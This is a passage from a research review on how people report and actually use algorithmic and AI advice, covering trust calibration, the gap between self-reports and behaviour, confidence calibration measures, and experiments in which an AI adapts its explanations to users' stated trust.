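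The mismatch may arise partly because these experiments gave everyone advice without requiring them to ask for it. Baines and colleagues distinguish asking for advice from using it, and a preference might mostly affect the asking. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two forecasting experiments in which people had to request advice from an advisor of their choice. Their choices matched the preferences people had stated in earlier research, and most chose the combined human–algorithm source when it was available. They revised their forecasts in much the same way whichever source they chose, and having the combined source available did not make their forecasts more accurate.

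This would add a first step to the two-step models, in which people decide whom to ask. Stated preferences seem to predict that step fairly well and the later ones hardly at all. The evidence on the later steps is imperfect, because people who choose an algorithm may differ from people who choose a human, which could hide an effect of the source. When people had to pay for advice, they asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy from it when they did ask. Someone who says "I like to check with the algorithm" may therefore do so only when checking is free.

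Findings can seem to conflict when some studies ask people what they prefer and others measure how they use advice. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, discuss why feedback appeared to push people away from algorithms in one group of forecasting studies and towards them in another. The first group gave people several facts to forecast from and asked which kind of forecast they preferred. The second had people forecast from a series of past values and measured how they took advice. Because the two groups differed in both task and measure, the conflict could have come from the measure rather than the task.

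### Low trust and frequent use among students

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students about getting help with their studies. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors but often avoided asking them for fear of seeming incompetent. They thought AI tools made mistakes but used them heavily, because the tools were always available and nobody would judge the students for asking. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at 2 a.m.

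Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance can move in opposite directions, but they did not observe the students' reliance on AI. During the interviews, the students compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI, and said which they preferred. They also reported using AI heavily outside the interviews. The study therefore compares reported trust with reported use, without a record of behaviour to support either.

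Frequent use also differs from reliance as defined here. A student who asks a chatbot ten questions a night and checks every answer may seldom let it change her mind. One student said they could check the AI's mistakes in private and admitted using it more than was wise. That student may have relied on it heavily or checked it a lot.

The interviews suggest a reason trust ratings predict use poorly. A student with nobody else to ask may consult an advisor she distrusts. If so, the correlation between trust and use should be weaker at night or close to a deadline than in the afternoon, when a teaching assistant is available. Researchers could check this with timestamped logs.

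### Limited access to one's own reasoning

In the studies so far, reports and behaviour may differ because people don't know how they made their decisions. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe the process behind a judgement, so when a researcher asks for the reason, they offer a plausible theory. In one demonstration, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

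Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the value of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. People can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to during a task. They do worse when researchers ask afterwards about causes they never noticed, as Nisbett and Wilson did.

These positions are largely compatible when applied to advice. A person pricing an apartment can probably report that she looked at the model's price before thinking of her own, because she was aware of doing so. She may not be able to report that seeing it raised her estimate by $50,000, because she never made an estimate without it. By this reasoning, "I looked at the model first" is more credible than "the model made little difference". Think-aloud sessions help with the first kind of statement, but they can't show what her estimate would have been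 without the model.

Researchers could test whether people have limited access to how advice affects them by randomly giving them different advice about the same case. If some see 140 and others 160, the difference between the groups' answers shows how strongly the advice influenced them. Participants would then report how much the advice had influenced them. The researchers would also describe the task to people who had not done it and ask them to guess how much the advice had influenced the participants. If the guesses were as accurate as the reports, the participants probably based their reports on general beliefs about how advice works, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

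To test whether people have specific insight into their own reliance, researchers would need each person's weight of advice from a judgement-first task. A person with some insight should describe her own weight more accurately than that of another participant who saw the same cases. *Annie, Are You Okay?* takes a step in this direction by measuring separately whether people recognised the AI's influence and how much their decisions changed.

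### One description for many decisions

A person can know what she did and still summarise it misleadingly. Suppose she judges 40 cases, copies the AI on the 12 she finds hardest and decides the other 28 alone. "I mostly used my own judgement" is true, but 30% of her answers came from the AI. If she would have got most of those 12 wrong on her own, the AI also accounts for nearly all of her improvement over working alone. Some of the 80 people who told Alufaisan and colleagues that they had used the data may have been giving this kind of summary.

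The students who switched to an unreliable chatbot's answers may have had the same difficulty with their ratings. They had to give a single rating that covered questions they felt sure about, where they mostly resisted the chatbot, and a question on which they were nearly guessing.

Researchers can detect this problem by asking for a report after every decision and another at the end. If a person's reports on single decisions match what she did, but her final report doesn't match her average reliance, the error is in the summary. Warren and colleagues collected a report after every decision but published only comparisons between averages. Their records should also show whether people were more likely to accept a particular verdict when they ticked it as a basis for that decision.

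Asking a person after each case whether she used the AI may lead her to think about it more and use it differently. Researchers could test this by asking only half of the participants after each case and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

### Forgetting and appearing independent

Forgetting could produce a similar mismatch. Participants in the study by Alufaisan and colleagues described their strategy after 10 practice cases and 50 real ones, and may have remembered mainly the last few or the most surprising. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to give the same report straight after each decision, at the end of the session or a week later. If the reports matched behaviour less well as the delay grew, that would be evidence of forgetting.

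Researchers might also show people their own recorded decisions and ask again how they used the advice. If their answers became more accurate, the improvement would be harder to interpret, because a person could work out how she used the advice from the record, just as a stranger could. Asking why she accepted one answer and rejected another would be more useful, if her reasons also predict her choices on new cases.

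People may remember how much help they had but prefer not to admit it. Copying an AI can sound lazy, and professionals may want to show that their judgement is worth paying for. People may also overstate their use, for example in a company whose managers want staff to use a new tool. Either motive would change what people report without changing how much they rely on the advice.

A study could test for such a motive by changing how much reliance seems acceptable after participants have made their last decision. Half could read that skilled people rely heavily on the AI, and the other half that skilled people rely on it very little. Since the message would come too late to change behaviour, any difference between the two groups' reports would have to come from the message. It might affect memory as well as honesty, though, because a participant who is unsure how much she relied on the AI may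 use the message as a clue.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by recording each person's weight of advice and paying a bonus for estimating it correctly. If the bonus makes reports more accurate, people knew more than they had been saying or had not tried hard to remember. No improvement would make it more likely that people have limited access to how much they used the advice.

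### Agreement by coincidence

Sometimes an accurate report seems wrong because the measure of behaviour is faulty. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the AI had influenced their decisions, and the researchers recorded whether each final answer matched the AI's. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and a participant is right 70% of the time alone, with unrelated errors. She will match the AI in 60% of trials without looking at its answers. If she gives the lowest rating for influence, her report will be accurate, but the record of matches will seem to contradict it.

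Coincidental agreement can also weaken the correlation between reports and behaviour. Accurate people agree with an accurate AI more often because they tend to reach the same answers on their own. If they also need the AI less and say so, the people who report the least influence may have high agreement rates. The correlation could then be near zero or negative even if every report was correct.

Recording each person's answer before they see the advice would show when they agreed with the AI by coincidence. But *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that researchers usually can't observe this first answer when students use a chatbot in their ordinary studies. In an experiment without first answers, researchers can compare people who say they ignored the advice with a group that never saw it. If both groups agree with the AI equally often on the same cases, the apparent mismatch between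 what people said and what they did came from counting agreement as reliance.

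## What a reported strategy says about trust calibration

Trust is well calibrated when it matches the advisor's accuracy. Reports such as "I followed it" or "I ignored it" are evidence of how much a person trusted the advisor, but not of how much trust it deserved. To judge that, researchers need to know who was right when the person and the advisor disagreed.

### Correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

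Researchers often use two measures in judgement-first studies. The correction rate is the share of a person's initially wrong answers that she corrects when the advice is right. The retention rate is the share of her initially right answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They trace both to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues and found them in nearly half of the 22 studies they reviewed.

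The person in the earlier example reached 84% accuracy by using an advisor only when unsure. In 1,000 cases, she and the advisor would agree from the start on 630. Only the advisor would be right in 180, and only she would be right in 190.

| Strategy | Wrong answers corrected, out of 180 | Right answers kept, out of 190 | Right in the end, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 180 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 750 |
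| Ignoring | 0 (0%) | 190 (100%) | 760 |
| Switching in a random half of disagreements | 90 (50%) | 95 (50%) | 755 |
| Consulting only when unsure, then following | 135 (75%) | 135 (71%) | 840 |

Always following the advice gives a perfect correction rate and a retention rate of zero. Always ignoring it gives the reverse, though here the two strategies are almost equally accurate. Someone who switches at random can have rates anywhere in between, but they will add up to about 100%. Someone who consults the advisor only when unsure has a total of 146%. The excess over 100% means that she can tell, to some extent, when to take the advice, which neither rate shows on its own.

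Both measures leave out cases where the person and the advisor agreed from the start. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older definition of over-reliance, which counts every final answer that matches wrong advice. By that definition, someone who ignored the advisor in all 1,000 cases would still have an over-reliance rate of 24%, because she would make 60 of the advisor's 250 mistakes herself.

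Someone with a retention rate of zero doesn't necessarily trust an advisor too much. If the advisor is more accurate than she is and she can't tell its good advice from its bad, always following it can be her best choice. Her trust in the advisor as a whole would then be well calibrated.

### What each strategy implies

We can't tell from a reported strategy whether someone's trust is calibrated unless we also know how accurate the person is, how accurate the algorithm is, and how often both are wrong on the same cases.

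If a person says she followed the advice, comparing her accuracy alone with the advisor's shows whether following it helped, and the overlap in their errors shows how many correct answers she gave up. Suppose she is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases and the advisor on 80%. If the advisor fails only on cases that she would also get wrong, she loses no correct answers by following it. If their errors are independent, she would have been right and the advisor wrong in 14% of all cases, and she gets all of these wrong by following it. She could have kept some of these correct answers only if she had a way to recognise those cases.

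People who say "I ignored it" may have calibrated their trust well or badly. Suppose the advisor is right on 75% of cases. An expert who is right on 90% has good reason to ignore it, since following it would lower her accuracy by 15 percentage points. A person who is right on 65% would be 10 points more accurate by following it. If they ignore the advisor, both could report the same strategy, and both have a correction rate of zero and a retention rate of 100%. The Stall Catchers players who said they ignored the assistant came from a group that was less accurate than it on average, so their low trust was probably a mistake.

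Even the expert may be wrong to ignore all the advice. If she gets every case right in the easiest 80% and half of the rest, she is right on 90% overall. She could reach 95% by taking the advice on the hard cases, if the advisor is right on 75% of those too.

Researchers can tell more about whether a person's trust is well calibrated when she says she adjusted towards the advice, at least if she says how far. By the earlier formula for unbiased and independent errors, giving the advice a weight of 30% is right only if the advisor's squared error is about 2.3 times hers. If it is half of hers, the best weight is 67%, and she trusts the advisor too little. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a weight of 30% is right when the advisor's squared error is only about 1.5 times hers. A report such as "I moved a little towards it" is too vague for this calculation.

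When people anchor on a model's advice, their corrections are better evidence of calibration than their starting point is. A person who always takes 10% off a model's price is well calibrated if the model usually overprices by about 10%. If the model's errors vary, her corrections should be larger when its advice is worse, as the physicians' seemed to be in the 2026 sepsis experiment. To check this, researchers need the right answers and a record of each correction, and a person's report that she started from the model's number provides neither.

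### Consulting only when unsure

This strategy is the hardest to judge from a report because it depends on the person's confidence as well as her trust. As the earlier calculations showed, it helps only if the advisor is more accurate than she is on the cases she feels unsure about.

In the main task of a series of experiments in Sydney, psychology students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. On easy displays, many of the dots moved together, and on hard ones almost none did. An algorithm gave the right direction 70% of the time on both kinds, and the researchers told the students so. In one experiment, 162 students could request the algorithm's answer by pressing a key and waiting a second.

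| | Easy displays | Hard displays |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice, without the algorithm | About 94% | 53% |
| Share of displays on which students requested the algorithm | 8% | 30% to 40% |
| Accuracy in the test, with the algorithm available | 95% | 61% |
| Accuracy of the algorithm | 70% | 70% |

The students seem to have known where the algorithm could help. They rarely asked for its advice on easy displays, where following it would have hurt them. On hard displays in the test, students who had practised on hard displays asked for advice 40% of the time, compared with 30% for those who had practised only on easy ones. Failing in practice apparently made students more willing to use help.

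But they still used the algorithm too little. They would have reached 70% by following it on every hard display, so the rise from 53% to 61% was about half of the possible gain. In a later experiment with 65 students, the researchers told about half of them that following the algorithm on all the hard displays was the best strategy. Those students requested the algorithm's help on 56% of hard displays and the others on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and others may have wanted to practise, so their low use may reflect their goals more than their trust.

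A student who asked for help on 40% of the hard displays and one who asked on all of them could both say, "I used the algorithm when it was hard." Both would be right about when they trusted the algorithm, but their answer wouldn't show whether they trusted it enough. The task also made it unusually easy to feel unsure at the right times, because almost nobody could see the direction of the dots on a hard display, whereas a difficult medical image can look straightforward to someone who misreads it.

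### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

Researchers can measure how well confidence fits accuracy by asking people how sure they are of each answer. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, used a standard measure called expected calibration error. It groups a person's $N$ answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group $m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers $n_m$ in each group:

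$$\text{expected calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\right|$$

Suppose a person says she is 95% sure on half her cases and is right on 85% of them. On the other half, she says she is 80% sure and is right on 55%. Her calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 25 = 17.5 percentage points, which is poor.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that someone can consult an advisor well. A person who says she is 70% sure of every answer, and is right on 70%, has a calibration error of zero but no idea which cases to get help with. The overconfident person in the example at least knows which half is harder. She should use a 75%-accurate advisor on that half, but she would first have to learn that when she says she is 80% sure, she is right only about half the time.

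Ma and colleagues began with a judgement-first task in which people predicted others' incomes. They found more errors when people's confidence didn't match whether they were right. Someone who consults an advisor only when unsure never looks at the advice that could correct a wrong answer she is sure of. She may also abandon a right answer she is unsure of because the advice is wrong.

The researchers then tested, without any AI involved, three ways of bringing people's confidence closer to their accuracy. Prompting people to think of the opposite answer and giving them feedback on their calibration both helped, though people found thinking of the opposite more demanding and liked it less. Having people treat their answers as bets did not clearly help.

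In a final experiment with an AI, calibrating people's confidence improved their decisions and reduced under-reliance, but did not reduce over-reliance. This may be because overconfidence was the more common problem. Making overconfident people less sure would lead them to accept correct advice more often, but wouldn't help them notice wrong advice. Similarly, in an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 participants, summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted.

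People also have to judge how sure the advisor is. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked members of the public to screen photographs for skin cancer with an AI that was right on 12 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no information about the AI's confidence. Others saw its original confidence score, a percentage corrected to match its actual accuracy, or the corrected figure as a frequency, such as nine out of ten similar cases. Correcting the percentage had no significant benefit by itself. Showing the corrected figure as a frequency seemed to help people adjust their reliance and made them less inclined to stick with their first answer. A person who says she followed the AI "when it was sure" may therefore have misunderstood how sure it was.

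In the skin cancer task, participants preferred false alarms to missed cancers, so how readily they switched depended on their first answer. Someone who accepts "cancer" from an AI but rejects "no cancer" may trust it equally in both cases and worry more about missing a cancer. The correction and retention rates count both mistakes equally, so they would understate how well calibrated that person is.

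### How taking advice changes confidence

People's confidence can change while they use an advisor. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 200 Americans write plans for four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. For each event, participants could request a plan written by ChatGPT. The researchers had removed a key step from each of these plans. Participants requested the plan more when they were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI, as one would expect if they consulted it when unsure.

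Afterwards, people who had requested the plan were more confident in the AI than before, while those who had declined it were more confident in themselves. Each group therefore saw more reason to do the same again. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the AI's plan to a random selection of 300 people, and seeing it raised their confidence in the AI and in themselves. Yet although people who used the AI's plans made more detailed plans of their own, they tended to miss the step that the AI's plans left out.

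Because of these changes, confidence ratings given at the end of a task are a poor guide to why someone used the advice. A person who asked for help because she felt unsure may say afterwards that she felt quite confident. She may also trust the advice more because of how it is written. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

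### Judging an advisor without feedback

The people planning parties never learned what was missing from the AI's plans. Outside experiments, too, people often don't find out whether advice was right, so they have to judge an advisor by something else, most obviously how often it agrees with them.

If a person is right on a share $a$ of yes-or-no cases and an advisor on a share $b$, and their errors are independent, they will agree on

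$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of all cases. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate advisor on 62% of cases and with a 60%-accurate one on 54%. Agreement does point to the better advisor, but a 20-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 8 points. It also makes good advisors look worse than they are. Even a perfect advisor would agree with her only 70% of the time, because she would be wrong on the rest.

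She can do better by taking her own confidence into account. If she is 95% sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, the advisor is probably wrong, but if she is only 55% sure, she learns almost nothing from the disagreement. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people judge advisors this way. Participants decided which of two boxes contained more dots, said how sure they were, heard an advisor's recorded voice and answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. The participants thought of the advisors as people, so the results may not fully apply to algorithms.

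In the first experiment, the advisors' errors were independent of the 46 participants' own errors. Participants trusted advisors who were right 80% of the time more than those who were right 60% of the time, and gave their advice more weight. These effects did not differ reliably between participants who learned whether their answers were right and those who did not.

A second experiment, also with 46 participants, broke the link between agreement and accuracy. The clearest comparison is between two of its four advisors.

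| | Agreeable but inaccurate advisor | Accurate but less agreeable advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the participant was right | 79% | 79% |
| Agreed when the participant was wrong | 83% | 17% |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |

These two advisors responded the same way to the participant's right answers and differed only in whether they repeated her mistakes or disagreed with them. The inaccurate advisor agreed with her a little more often when she was wrong than when she was right, so its agreement should have made her slightly less sure of her answer.

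Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisors that agreed with them more often, and the ratings showed no effect of accuracy. An advisor could therefore gain their trust by making the same mistakes as they did. Accuracy did affect how far the advice moved their answers, though less than agreement did, so participants may have had some sense of which advisors were good that didn't show in their ratings. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings much more, but people still preferred advisors who agreed with them.

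In a third experiment, all the advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often. Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to an advisor who agreed with them mostly when they were confident. With feedback, they preferred one who agreed mostly when they were unsure but right, which is when support is more useful. The ratings without feedback fit the idea that people weight agreement by their own confidence, although the difference between these two advisors in those ratings could have been due to chance.

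A person who says she ignored an advisor because it was "often wrong" may mean that it often disagreed with her. Judging an advisor this way can be sound if she is accurate and knows when she is unsure, but if she is overconfident, she will blame the advisor for disagreements in which it was right. Feedback can correct this. In the chatbot experiments described earlier, students who received no feedback rated an assistant that was always wrong no lower than one that was right half the time.

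### Trust from one decision to the next

Trust can change during a task, just as a strategy can. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 decisions. In the first experiment, 60 members of the public answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of symptoms. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, answered again and learned who was right.

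The trust people reported after one decision predicted what they did on the next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor and the AI initially disagreed.

Across the three groups of participants, trust correlated with the switch rate at 0.80 to 0.95. That is far higher than the correlation between trust and acceptance in the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, but Srinivasan and Thomason first averaged the decisions made at each level of trust. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so trust would predict any one decision much less well. The averages also mix changes within a person with differences between people, since someone who always trusts the AI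 contributes most of her decisions to the high end of the scale.

If people switch to the AI's answer more often as their trust rises, they will accept more wrong advice and more right advice, even if they stay just as good at telling the two apart. This could explain Srinivasan and Thomason's results without their claim that very high or low trust is a cognitive bias that clouds judgement. Extreme trust was also bound to look bad in this study, because the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. On the science questions, people working alone were right 67% of the time, and one version of the AI was right 71% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in only about 55% of disagreements. With a much better AI, high trust would be appropriate, as the researchers acknowledge.

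Further experiments tested whether an AI could reduce mistakes by changing its help according to the user's trust. In one, when trust fell below 5, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. In another, when trust rose above 8, it gave reasons its answer might be wrong.

| Change in the AI's help | Effect on the targeted mistake | Effect on accuracy when people and the AI first disagreed |
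|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation when trust was low | Under-reliance fell by 13% to 31% | Rose by 10% to 19% |
| Reasons for doubt when trust was high | Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% | Rose by 8% to 20% |

The figures compare moments of low or high trust in these groups with similar moments in groups that got no explanations. Explaining every answer worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. This suggests that the timing mattered. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the explanations could change people's later trust. If an explanation quickly restores some people's trust, the remaining moments of low trust come from a different mix of people than in the groups that got none.

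Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. After a supporting explanation appeared, participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. When people with high trust saw no explanation but had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice, inappropriate reliance fell and accuracy rose. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" before it answered did not help.

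The researchers repeated the test on science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1, in place of the simulated AI. When trust was low or high, accuracy was 58% with unchanged help and 68% when the model adapted its explanations. Adapting them requires a measure of the user's trust, which the researchers could not reliably estimate from the record of interactions. Their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with the trust people reported, so for now users would have to be asked how much they trust the system.
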